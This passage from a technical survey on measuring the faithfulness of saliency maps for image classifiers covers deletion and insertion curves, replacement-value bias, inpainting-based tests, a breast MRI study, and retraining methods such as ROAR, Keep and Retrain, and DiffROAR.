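Suppose that the probability is 0.9 for the intact image and 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0 after the removal of 25, 50, 75 and 100% of the pixels. Each quarter of the curve contributes its width times the average of its two end points:

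$$0.25\times(0.65+0.30+0.15+0.05)=0.2875$$

AOPC is the mean fall from the starting value of the same curve. In the example, the falls are 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, so AOPC is 0.58. The deletion area also depends on the classifier's initial confidence. If every probability in the example were half as large, the area would be about 0.14, although the map would be no better. To correct for this dependence, *Saliency-R1* (2026), which applies deletion and insertion to a model that produces text about images, rescales the output so that the blank image and the original are the two ends of the scale.

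Petsiuk and colleagues reported these scores on the ImageNet validation images, rounded here to three decimals:

| Method | Deletion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.116 | 0.662 | 0.592 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.109 | 0.677 | 0.615 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.101 | 0.694 | 0.617 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.098 | 0.727 | 0.666 |

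RISE came first in every column. However, it makes its maps by dimming parts of the image towards zero and measuring how the classifier responds. The deletion test also sets pixels to zero, so some of RISE's lead on deletion may come from this similarity.

The two scores use different fillings for practical reasons. Petsiuk and colleagues noted that if the first pixels restored to a plain canvas form an oval, the classifier may label the image a balloon. A blurred canvas avoids these sharp edges, and every method had a higher insertion score with it. They rejected blur for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what a small blurred patch contains from its surroundings, so the probability hardly falls. But a constant value leaves sharp-edged holes, which can mislead a classifier in the same way as the oval.

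### How the replacement value biases the result

In an image of a black dog in snow, with pixel values from 0 to 1, replacing pixels with black changes a coat pixel of 0.05 by only 0.05 but a snow pixel of 0.95 by 0.95. If the classifier relies on the dog, a faithful map ranks the coat first, so the first deletion steps barely change the image. If a map wrongly ranks the snow first, those steps change the image drastically, and the map may well get the better score. Replacing pixels with white has the opposite bias, and replacing them with the average colour barely changes pixels that are already close to it.

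Some attribution methods share this bias. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients gives no credit to black pixels, which are also the pixels that black replacement cannot change. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) used zero as both the baseline for Integrated Gradients and the replacement value. On EfficientNet, one of the paper's four networks, Integrated Gradients had the smallest deletion area of all the methods, 0.078. Using the same value for both may explain part of that result.

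### Confusion that has nothing to do with importance

Distribution shift can lower the probability even if the missing pixels were unimportant. The holes in a half-erased photograph have edges, which the network's early layers detect like any other edges, and scattered holes add a fine pattern to the whole picture. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, show photographs in which they deleted, blurred or averaged randomly chosen pixels. Most of the content is still visible, but the classifiers' predictions change.

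Removing pixels in a random order helps to detect this effect but can't isolate it. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) included random masking in a pixel-flipping comparison, using both zeros and noise to fill the removed pixels. It concluded that the output declines both because the removed pixels held information and because an image full of isolated pixels is unfamiliar. Random masking removes information too, so its curve doesn't measure unfamiliarity alone and can't be subtracted from the others to correct for it.

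This unfamiliarity can also favour some maps over others. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of attribution methods, ran pixel flipping on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 and replaced the removed pixels with a simple estimate from the surrounding image. The curve for Integrated Gradients fell by far the fastest at first, but then flattened out. The review links the steep fall to adversarial examples, which it did not find with LRP or with a method that covers one region at a time. If altering a few pixels can fool the classifier, a steep curve shows that the map found sensitive pixels, but not necessarily the ones that supported the original answer.

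There may be no replacement value that solves both problems. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared replacement values and found that those that removed more information also moved the images away from the training data faster. Blurring keeps an image similar to the training data but leaves some evidence behind, while a plain colour removes the evidence but makes the image unlike the training data. Other researchers retrain the classifier on images with pixels erased or replace pixels with adversarially altered versions, but both methods change what the test measures.

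There is still no standard replacement for removed pixels. *FRInGe* (2026) uses a blurred image as the reference for both deletion and insertion. *DEX-AR* (2026) replaces deleted pixels with the dataset average but starts insertion from a heavily blurred image. Scores with the same name can therefore come from quite different tests. *MambaLIFT* (2026) is more careful. It specified the average colour in advance as the main replacement value, then repeated the evaluation with blur on the same maps.

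### The dispute between deletion and insertion

Fel, Cadène and colleagues (2021), in *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis*, argued that deletion is the better of the two tests. The first few steps largely determine the score in both tests. Deletion starts with images close to the real one, which the map is supposed to explain, while insertion starts with images close to an artificial one and far from the real one. Novello and colleagues made the same argument and added that the choice of starting image probably has an unwanted effect on the insertion score.

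Fel and colleagues tested their own attribution method, Sobol, which masks many regions at random and measures how much each region contributes to the variation in the output. They report deletion results in the main text and insertion results in the supplement. The table shows some of the results on 2,000 ImageNet images.

| Method | Deletion, ResNet50V2 | Insertion, ResNet50V2 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Insertion, VGG-16 |
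|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.235 | 0.233 | 0.168 | 0.166 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.123 | 0.264 | 0.095 | 0.237 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.130 | 0.445 | 0.106 | 0.374 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.141 | 0.524 | 0.118 | 0.438 |
| RISE | 0.127 | 0.546 | 0.121 | 0.484 |
| Sobol | 0.121 | 0.370 | 0.109 | 0.313 |

On ResNet50V2, Sobol and Integrated Gradients have the best deletion scores, while RISE and Grad-CAM have the best insertion scores. Integrated Gradients ranks second on deletion but scores only slightly above the random order on insertion. On VGG-16, it has the best deletion score in the table and the worst insertion score of any attribution method.

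Sobol's lead of 0.002 on deletion is too small to mean much, since Novello and colleagues later reported margins of error between 0.003 and 0.006 for ResNet-50 deletion scores from 1,000 images. The reversal on insertion is much larger than those margins.

The scores for occlusion, which covers one patch at a time, suggest a fault in the experiment. With ResNet50V2, occlusion scored 0.350 on deletion and 0.154 on insertion, both worse than a random order. The similar sliding-window method did far better in the RISE paper. The pixels may have been ranked in reverse order of importance, which could explain both scores.

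The researchers who prefer deletion proposed methods that benefit from that preference. Novello and colleagues introduced HSIC, which measures the statistical dependence between masking a region and the model's output. With ResNet-50, the more accurate version of HSIC beat RISE on deletion (0.105 to 0.114) but lost on insertion (0.481 to 0.554). They suggested that deletion favours sharp maps, which pick out a few decisive regions, while insertion favours spread-out maps, which also restore useful secondary information.

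They tested this on MobileNetV2 by changing only the resolution of HSIC, from a 6 by 6 grid to a 10 by 10 grid, which makes the map sharper. The deletion area improved from 0.097 to 0.090, while the insertion area worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. These are averages over 27 runs on 1,000 images. Since the method and the network stayed the same, this is good evidence that the two scores reward different map shapes, in addition to any difference in faithfulness.

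Both tests cover the whole range from the intact image to the artificial one, so the argument about starting points is weaker than it looks. When they use the same replacement value, insertion passes through the same images as a deletion test that removes the least relevant pixels first. For example, removing the lowest-ranked 80% of the pixels produces the same picture as restoring the highest-ranked 20% to a blank canvas. The tests differ in where along that range they separate good maps from poor ones. A good map causes the largest changes while most of the photograph is intact under deletion, and while most of it is missing under insertion.

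According to *Back to the Baseline*, an insertion test starts from an image unlike the training data, so it rewards maps that return the classifier to familiar images in the fewest steps. This also makes insertion scores less dependent on the replacement value than deletion scores, contrary to what Novello and colleagues expected. A compact patch of the real photograph probably makes the image familiar sooner than the same number of scattered pixels, which would help to explain the low insertion scores of Integrated Gradients. Deletion starts near the real image but may still have the opposite bias, since scattered holes can disrupt an image more than a single large one.

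Some researchers therefore combine the two directions. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) subtracts the area under the curve for removing the most relevant pixels first from the area for removing the least relevant first. It reports that this difference is more reliable than the separate areas, which rank methods inconsistently when the replacement value changes. *MambaLIFT* uses the same difference. If the least-relevant-first area in the worked example were 0.70, the combined score would be 0.70 − 0.2875 = 0.4125. A random order scores zero on average, and damage that is equally severe in both directions cancels out. Some of the bias remains if scattered and compact holes do unequal damage.

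### Repainting the removed pixels

Cohen and colleagues replaced the removed pixels with realistic content. They used Stable Diffusion, a program that generates images from text, to repaint the regions that the map ranks highest, and prompted it with the name of the class that the classifier ranked second. If the map marks the evidence for the top class, this repainting should make the classifier choose the second class instead. A change to any other class counts as a failure, which excludes many of the odd answers that damaged images produce, such as "jigsaw puzzle".

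To find out which classes Stable Diffusion can draw, they first generated 20 pictures of each class and kept the class if the classifier recognised at least half of them. This left 661 classes for ResNet-50 and VGG and 704 for ViT, a vision transformer, which processes an image as a set of square patches. For each test image, they averaged the map over patches of 16 by 16 pixels and, in separate trials, repainted 10 to 50% of the image, starting with the most important patches. They stopped at 50% because beyond that Stable Diffusion often added another object.

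A successful trial does not automatically get full marks. The attribution method produces a second map, this time of the repainted image and for the new class. Let $T'$ be the highest-ranked pixels in this map, $T$ those in the original image's map for the same class, and $M$ the repainted area. The trial scores

$$w=\frac{|T'\cap(T\cup M)|}{|T'|}$$

A trial scores 0.8 if 80% of the pixels now supporting the runner-up are in the repainted area or supported it before the repainting. This score is meant to check whether the repainting caused the change.

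Cohen and colleagues then measured how well each test separates attribution methods from a random map. They rescaled the scores of each test to the same range and calculated the distance between the methods' average and the random map's score:

| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Average colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
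| Repainting | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

Repainting gives the widest separation on the three convolutional networks, and blur is slightly ahead on ViT. For all three convolutional networks, the older tests favour SmoothGrad, while repainting favours Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient-based method. Cohen and colleagues suspect that SmoothGrad's scattered maps did well on the older tests because scattered damage confuses the classifier.

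Repainting, however, may penalise scattered maps because Stable Diffusion cannot paint a convincing object into isolated pixels. The test therefore averages the map over patches, and repainting pixel by pixel gave poorer results, particularly for the convolutional networks. A random map also selects scattered patches, so this limitation may explain some of the gap between it and the other maps. A more demanding control would be a compact region chosen without the classifier, such as a box in the centre of the image. Stable Diffusion could probably paint the runner-up class there quite well, regardless of what the classifier had relied on. The weight $w$ also depends on the attribution method under test, so a method can influence its own score.

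In a user study, 22 participants gave 656 responses comparing maps in cases where the repainting test and an older test disagreed about which method was better. They overwhelmingly chose the map that the repainting test scored higher. Cohen and colleagues take this as evidence of both faithfulness and plausibility, but by Jacovi and Goldberg's argument it supports only plausibility. The repainting test fills the holes with realistic content, but it is slow and works only for classes that the image generator can draw.

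### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) examined the choice of replacement value on medical scans. They trained a vision transformer to classify breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. They then removed patches from 116 test scans in steps of 5%, using four methods. Two methods filled the patches with black or white, using values far outside the range of the scans, and a third used the darkest value in each scan. The fourth, attention masking, leaves the pixel values unchanged and excludes the removed patches from attention, the mechanism through which a transformer's patches exchange information.

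The table shows the deletion areas for some of the methods; a lower area is better. Gradient Attention Rollout follows attention through the layers and weights it by the gradient of the class score.

| Method | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
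| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

Black replacement barely distinguishes any method from a random order, and HiResCAM does slightly worse than random. With three classes, guessing would give an area close to 0.35, so the first few black patches probably ruin the prediction regardless of what they cover. With attention masking, the best methods differ from the random order by 0.176.

The study concludes that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the replacement value, but its evidence for this is weaker for the top two places. Gradient Attention Rollout leads by 0.001 with black replacement and Grad-CAM leads by 0.010 with white, but the confidence intervals overlap in both cases. There is much stronger evidence that a poor replacement value can hide the difference between a good map and a random one. The paper also gives the deletion area of another method, GMAR, under attention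 masking as 0.412 in one table and about 0.445 in another, without explaining the difference.

Poolpol and colleagues also asked whether it is fair to compare maps made for a particular class with maps that ignore the class, such as those that only show attention. They averaged each class-specific method's maps over the three classes and repeated the test with attention masking. Grad-CAM's deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random order's 0.512, and its insertion area fell from 0.637 to 0.528. Much of its advantage therefore seems to come from its maps being specific to one class. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients, whereas the originals kept only positive contributions, so this change may explain some of the difference.

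The study lists the size of the removed regions and the choice of class to track as further pitfalls, but its experiments vary neither. The choice of class matters here because the classifier was right on only 57% of the test scans. If it classifies a malignant scan as benign, removing the pixels that led to that prediction should lower the probability of "benign" but may raise the probability of "malignant". A test that tracks the correct diagnosis would then give a low score to a map that accurately explains the mistake. Tracking only the predicted class also has a limitation. According to *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025), deletion and insertion do not measure whether a map distinguishes that class from a similar one, which may be the main reason a doctor deciding between benign and malignant would look at the map.

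Attention masking removes the need for a replacement value, but it works only in networks that use attention. The transformer must also classify scans with missing patches, so its confidence can fall for reasons other than the loss of important evidence. The study covers one classifier of moderate accuracy and one medical task, so its ranking of methods may not hold for other classifiers or tasks.

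## Retraining the classifier after removing pixels (ROAR)

A classifier may fail on a partly erased photograph because the erased pixels held evidence it needed, or because it was never trained on such images. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to rule out the second explanation by training a new classifier on the erased photographs. They erased a random 90% of the pixels in every ImageNet photograph and filled the gaps with the average colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of the intact test images correctly, but only 0.5% of the erased ones. A ResNet-50 trained on erased photographs classified 63.53% of the erased test images correctly. Retraining recovered more than four fifths of the lost accuracy, so most of the drop came from unfamiliar input.

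Their benchmark applies the same idea to saliency maps. They called it ROAR, short for "remove and retrain".

### The procedure

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. Compute a saliency map for every image in both the training set and the test set, and rank each image's pixels.
3. In every image, replace the highest-ranked $t$ percent of the pixels with the average value of each colour channel.
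4. Train a new classifier of the same architecture, from random starting weights, on the altered training images and their original labels.
5. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

Hooker and colleagues repeated steps 3 to 5 for $t$ = 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, and trained five networks each time because training is partly random. Lower accuracy indicates a better map, since it means the removed pixels carried the information. The controls are a random ranking and a Sobel filter, a simple edge detector.

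*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives pseudocode for a version of ROAR in which each map explains the class that the first classifier predicted, so the procedure never uses a test image's true label to choose pixels. It produces one accuracy for a whole dataset. Researchers can use this accuracy to rank attribution methods, but a doctor can't use it to check whether the map of a particular scan is right.

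Hooker and colleagues argue that a replacement value is uninformative only if the model has learned to treat it that way. The average colour need not be neutral before retraining, because the new network sees it in every training image and can learn to ignore it.

### An artificial dataset with a known ranking

To check the procedure, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the class:

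$$\mathbf{x}=\frac{\mathbf{a}z}{10}+\mathbf{d}\eta+\frac{\epsilon}{10},\qquad y=\begin{cases}1 & z>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The number $z$ determines the class. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so $z$ affects only the first four features. The term $\mathbf{d}\eta$ is a disturbance that affects all 16 features and is about ten times as large as the signal. The term $\epsilon$ is a small amount of noise. New values of $z$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ are used for each example, while $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{d}$ stay fixed.

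They fitted a linear model by least squares and removed features in three orders: the four informative ones first, a random order, and the four informative ones last. The third order is the worst possible ranking of the features by how informative they are. Without retraining, it lowered accuracy quickly, so a removal test would have made it look like a reasonable explanation. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

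### Results on photographs

The main experiment used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food 101 (photographs of dishes), and tested 18 ways of ranking pixels. Three were basic methods: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, and Guided Backprop, which computes the gradient but blocks negative values as they pass back through the network. Others combined 15 maps computed from noisy copies of the image, either by averaging, as in SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared, or by taking the variance, as in VarGrad.

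The table shows the new network's accuracy, in percent, after the highest-ranked 90% of pixels are removed. The last two rows use the plain gradient as the underlying method.

| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact images | 76.68 | 66.65 | 84.54 |
| Random order | 63.53 | 38.12 | 68.37 |
| Sobel edge filter | 65.94 | 44.33 | 69.58 |
| Plain gradient | 66.75 | 56.08 | 78.36 |
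| Integrated Gradients | 68.20 | 60.30 | 80.87 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38 | 59.76 | 75.69 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.09 | 12.40 | 8.34 |
| VarGrad | 10.41 | 9.23 | 15.69 |

All three basic methods did worse than both controls. The paper describes them as worse than random at every level of removal, but in its own figures Guided Backprop was slightly better than random on all three datasets when 10% of pixels were removed, for example 58.47% against 60.11% on Birdsnap.

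Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse in some cases. On Birdsnap, a new network trained without the 90% of pixels that SmoothGrad ranked highest reached 65.02% accuracy, less than two points below the accuracy on intact images. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which start from the same noisy maps, did far better than all the other methods. The two are closely related because the average of the squares equals the variance plus the square of the average. If the noisy maps nearly cancel out, their average is close to zero and both methods rank the pixels almost identically.

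Hooker and colleagues could not explain why these two methods did so well, but they noticed that both tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. This difference may explain much of the two methods' success, since Song and colleagues later found that simply blurring a map usually improves its ROAR score.

Later experiments gave similar results. In *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) ran ROAR on Birdsnap and CIFAR-10, a set of very small photographs. The plain gradient and Integrated Gradients again did poorly, while Grad-CAM was among the best. Khakzar and colleagues suggested that Grad-CAM's smooth maps cover a feature completely, whereas grainy maps leave parts of it for the new network to learn from. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features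 with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) also remarked that methods with strong theoretical support, such as Integrated Gradients, score relatively low on ROAR and other removal tests.

The original set-up put Integrated Gradients at a disadvantage. Hooker and colleagues used a black baseline, so the method assigned black pixels zero importance, but they replaced removed pixels with the average colour, which changes black pixels. This mismatch can't fully explain the method's poor results, because it also did worse than random in a later study that used the same value for the baseline and the replacement pixels.

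### Keep and Retrain

In an appendix, Hooker and colleagues tried the reverse test, Keep and Retrain. They kept the highest-ranked pixels, replaced the rest and trained a new network, so higher accuracy is better. They found that the methods scored within a narrow range and concluded that the test distinguishes poorly between them. In their view, it is easier to find pixels worth keeping than those whose removal lowers accuracy the most.

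Much of this is because photographs are redundant. On ImageNet, keeping a random 10% of the pixels gave an accuracy of 63.60%, compared with 76.68% for intact images, so even an excellent map could raise accuracy by only about 13 points. Under ROAR, it could lower accuracy by more than 60 points. Birdsnap left more room for improvement. A random 10% gave 37.24% there, and the top 10% gave clearly higher accuracy, at 55.03% for VarGrad and 62.64% for Integrated Gradients.

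The two tests also rank the methods differently. With 10% of the pixels kept on ImageNet, Guided Backprop (71.03%) and Integrated Gradients (70.38%) beat the random order, while VarGrad (53.38%) fell ten points short of it. This nearly reverses the ROAR ranking. Guided Backprop is the oddest case because its top 10% and bottom 10% of pixels were both more useful to a new network than a random 10%, which couldn't happen if it simply ordered pixels from important to unimportant.

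*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on negative scores. Many maps give a pixel a negative score if it counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so it removes these pixels last, even though they may be highly informative.

Suppose a stroke appears in 30 pictures of a four and 70 pictures of a nine. A picture with this stroke originally has a 30% chance of being a four. The maps for the nines rank the stroke highly, so ROAR erases it from those pictures. The maps for the fours give it a negative score because it suggests a nine, so ROAR leaves it in. The stroke then occurs only in fours, and a new network can classify any picture that contains it as a four with certainty.

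Cai and colleagues ran both tests on MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and STL-10 (another set of small photographs), leaving 10% of the pixels in each image. Each pair in the table gives the accuracy with the top 90% of pixels removed (ROAR, lower is better), then the accuracy with only the top 10% kept (Keep and Retrain, higher is better).

| Dataset | Random order | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
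|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.6 | 88.9 / 94.4 | 89.3 / 97.3 | 97.0 / 99.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 74.1 / 72.6 | 84.2 / 83.5 | 79.5 / 83.9 |
| STL-10 | 60.2 | 62.2 / 60.4 | 65.9 / 62.7 | 60.7 / 72.0 |

Every method did worse than the random order under ROAR and better than it under Keep and Retrain. Cai and colleagues conclude that Keep and Retrain separates methods well, and that the original finding came from mixing signed and unsigned maps. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad produce no negative scores, so the problem doesn't affect them, and their lead over the signed maps made ROAR look better at separating methods than it is.

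The original experiments support only part of this account. Hooker and colleagues also squared the basic maps without averaging over noisy copies, which makes the ranking depend on magnitude alone. The basic methods then did slightly better than random, as expected if negative scores had been hurting their results. But the gain was small. With 90% of pixels removed, the gain for Guided Backprop was 8.43 points, whereas VarGrad is more than 50 points ahead of the basic methods on ImageNet. Something other than the sign must explain most of that gap.

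### A different network

ROAR tests a retrained network, while the maps explain the original one. For this reason, *GANMEX* (2020) treats ROAR mainly as an indicator of how well a method finds the key features of a dataset. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) adds that comparisons between attribution methods are less fair because each method gets its own retrained network. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) leave ROAR out of their general framework because it changes the model, and the framework covers tests that vary the input to a fixed model.

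Hooker and colleagues anticipated the objection. If accuracy falls after pixels are removed, they consider it very likely that those pixels were informative to the original network. If accuracy doesn't fall, the pixels may have been of no use to the network, perhaps because their relation to the class was too complicated for it, as a non-linear relation would be for a linear model. ROAR's result is then correct. Alternatively, other pixels may contain the same information, in which case Hooker and colleagues expect accuracy to drop suddenly at a later stage, once all of those pixels have been removed too.

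The reply is least convincing when accuracy falls. A drop shows that the removed pixels held information that a network of this type can learn to use, but not that the original network used it. For example, given a faithful map for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, ROAR would remove the snow. A new network could then learn to tell the animals apart by their faces, so accuracy might hardly fall and the map would get a poor score. A map that marked both the snow and the animal would make accuracy fall sharply, even though the original classifier did not use the animal.

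The opposite error is also possible, and the artificial dataset probably contains it. A version with three features shows how:

$$x_1=0.2z+\eta,\qquad x_2=0.1z+\eta,\qquad x_3=\eta$$

Suppose that each feature also has a very small amount of independent noise. The third feature contains no information about the class, but a least-squares model still learns a multiple of $x_1-x_3$, because the subtraction cancels the disturbance and leaves $0.2z$. Setting $x_3$ to its average of zero leaves the model with $0.2z+\eta$, and its accuracy drops to about 56%, barely better than guessing. A retrained model can use $x_1-x_2$ instead, which equals $0.1z$, and recover almost all of the accuracy. ROAR would therefore rate $x_3$ as unimportant, although the original model relied on it as heavily as on $x_1$.

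In the 16-feature data, the disturbance affects every feature, so the original model almost certainly used the 12 "uninformative" features to cancel it. If so, the rapid fall in accuracy without retraining correctly measured, at least in part, what that model relied on. The "worst possible" ranking, though the worst guide to which features carry information about the class, need not be the worst description of the model.

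Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related problem for algorithms that deliberately select a few features and ignore the rest. They recommend hiding the ignored features before retraining so that the new model can't start using them, but they consider this unnecessary for deep networks, where every feature can contribute. Cai and colleagues object that a network may not use every feature it can. Machine learning theory doesn't guarantee that a trained network uses every relevant feature according to its true importance.

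ROAR assumes that the retrained network learns the same features as the original. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, state this assumption and cite evidence that networks of the same architecture learn similar features in different training runs. This evidence only partly supports the assumption, because ROAR also changes the training images.

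A less drastic option is to train one network on images with random gaps and explain that network. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) retrained networks on images with half of the patches removed at random. ResNet-50 then changed its prediction much less often when it lost irrelevant patches. Retraining made little difference to a vision transformer that skipped the missing patches, so Jain and colleagues consider it unnecessary for such networks. This option would allow all attribution methods to be tested on the same network, though a retrained ResNet would still differ from the one in use.

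### Redundant evidence

Other pixels often hold the same information as the removed ones. A network retrained on a random tenth of the pixels still reached 63.53% accuracy on ImageNet, which Hooker and colleagues take as a sign that many inputs are redundant. Removing the pixels that a faithful map marks as important may therefore lower accuracy only a little, because the retrained network can use other pixels instead.

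Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, conclude that a method is faithful to some degree if its ROAR score beats that of the random order. A method that fails this test isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the features it removes may be redundant with those that remain. On this reading, the poor results of Integrated Gradients and the other basic methods are inconclusive.

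Suppose a film review contains the sentences "The movie is great" and "I really liked it". A classifier may rely on "great" alone, and a faithful explanation would then mark only that word. If that word is removed, a retrained classifier can use "liked" and do just as well. Recursive ROAR addresses this problem by removing a tenth of the words, retraining the classifier, computing the importance of the remaining words with the new classifier, and repeating the process. Once the classifier relies on "liked", a faithful method should mark that word, and the next step removes it.

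Madsen and colleagues tested this on the 16-feature data, where the four informative features can substitute for one another. The original experiment avoided the problem by using fixed removal orders, but they ranked the features by the weights of a linear model. Recursive ROAR then matched the ideal removal order exactly, while ordinary ROAR did worse. On a dataset of long medical texts about diabetes, the gradient method counted as faithful only under recursive ROAR.

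Hooker and colleagues had already recommended recomputing the importance scores for very simple models that use only a few features. They considered it unnecessary for deep networks and impossible at the scale of their experiments. ROAR already tests a different network from the original, and the recursive version makes this problem worse because every set of scores after the first step explains a retrained classifier. A good result shows that a method works well across a series of related networks, which is weaker evidence that its map of the original network is accurate.

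### Cost and cheaper versions

Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered datasets for ROAR and Keep and Retrain combined, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. They also needed maps for all the training images, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million. Their version of Integrated Gradients computes 25 gradients per image. Combining it with SmoothGrad, which uses 15 noisy copies of each image, raises this to 375 gradients per image. For ImageNet, that is about 480 million gradients for one attribution method before any retraining begins.

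Few researchers have the computing power for this much retraining. Khakzar and colleagues compared eight methods at five levels of pixel removal with three runs each, which meant training 120 networks per dataset, and left out ImageNet because of the number of retraining sessions. Sarpong and Commey note that the computation required has kept such tests small, but still count the tests among the more defensible measures of faithfulness because they control for distribution shift.

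Cai and colleagues reduced the computation by adjusting the existing network instead of training a new one. In their fastest version, they keep the top-ranked pixels and retrain only the final layer, which turns the network's internal features into class scores. With 10% of the training images and 10% of the usual passes through them, this is about 100 times faster than Keep and Retrain. It also partly addresses the objection that retraining produces a different network, because the earlier layers don't change.

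Their evidence that the new tests are valid is weaker. On theoretical grounds, they expected Integrated Gradients to beat SmoothGrad and SmoothGrad to beat the plain gradient, and they took agreement with this order as a sign that a test works. On Swin, a transformer trained on ImageNet, Integrated Gradients did hardly better than random, and they attributed this to a fault in the method. Both judgements may be correct, but if we trust a test because its results match a theory, those results can't also be independent evidence for the theory.

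### DiffROAR

Shah and colleagues used retraining to examine a single assumption, that pixels with a large gradient matter more to the prediction than pixels with a small one. They ranked the pixels of each image by the size of the plain gradient. They then trained one set of networks on images that showed only the top $k$ percent of pixels and another set on images that showed only the bottom $k$ percent, with all other pixels set to zero. Their score is the difference in test accuracy:

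$$\text{DiffROAR}(k)=\text{Acc}(\text{top }k\%\text{ kept})-\text{Acc}(\text{bottom }k\%\text{ kept})$$

A positive score supports the assumption, a negative score contradicts it, and a random ranking scores zero on average. Keeping the bottom $k$ percent of pixels is the same as removing the top $100-k$ percent, so DiffROAR is a Keep and Retrain accuracy minus a ROAR accuracy.

Applied to the ImageNet results of Hooker and colleagues at $k=10$, the same subtraction gives the plain gradient a score of 67.63 − 66.75, or about 0.9 points, Integrated Gradients a score of 2.2, and VarGrad a score of 43. The basic methods therefore do slightly better than random, whereas ROAR alone placed them below it. Their top and bottom pixels were both unusually informative, and the subtraction cancels what the two have in common. Some of that common information may lie in the shape of the removed region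 and not in the remaining pixels.

Shah and colleagues tested simple fully connected networks on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing), ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet-10, a version of ImageNet with ten broad classes. They averaged the scores over five runs. For classifiers trained in the usual way, the score was positive on SVHN at every level below 100%, close to that of a random ranking on Fashion MNIST, and negative for both ResNets whenever $k$ was below 40%. A negative score means that a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest.

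Adversarially trained classifiers, which learned from images altered by PGD attacks, did much better. Their scores were positive at every level below 100% on SVHN and Fashion MNIST, and the ResNets also did reasonably well. Training against stronger attacks raised the scores further. With three other architectures and 20% of pixels kept, standard training gave scores of roughly −5, 2 and 1 points, compared with about 15 after adversarial training. Adversarial training therefore helped throughout, although standard networks did not always have negative scores.

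DiffROAR relies on the same assumption about retrained networks as ROAR, so Shah and colleagues also built BlockMNIST, a dataset in which they knew which pixels were relevant. Each image has two blocks, one above the other. One block, chosen at random, contains a handwritten 0 or 1 that determines the class, and the other contains a fixed pattern that carries no information. Both standard and adversarially trained networks reached 99.99% accuracy, and blanking out the pattern changed almost none of their predictions, so they evidently relied on the digit.

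The standard networks' gradients nevertheless highlighted both blocks, while those of the adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, the standard networks' gradients also highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that the gradient for one image can highlight places where the evidence appears in other images, which they call feature leakage. They found the same effect in standard networks with Integrated Gradients, LRP, Guided Backprop, SmoothGrad and occlusion.

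This supports the DiffROAR results without any retraining, but how to interpret it depends on what "importance" means. Drawing a digit over the pattern could well change the classification, so a large gradient there may correctly measure sensitivity. Shah and colleagues accept that the effect seems natural in hindsight, but they worry that someone looking at the map would conclude that the pattern itself had influenced the classification.

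## Information carried by the shape of the removed region (ROAD)

Suppose a classifier has to decide whether an object is on the left or the right side of a picture. A good saliency map highlights the object, so ROAR erases a region on the left of some pictures and on the right of others. The object is gone, but the retrained network can still classify every picture correctly from the position of the erased region. Its accuracy doesn't fall, so the good map gets the worst possible score.

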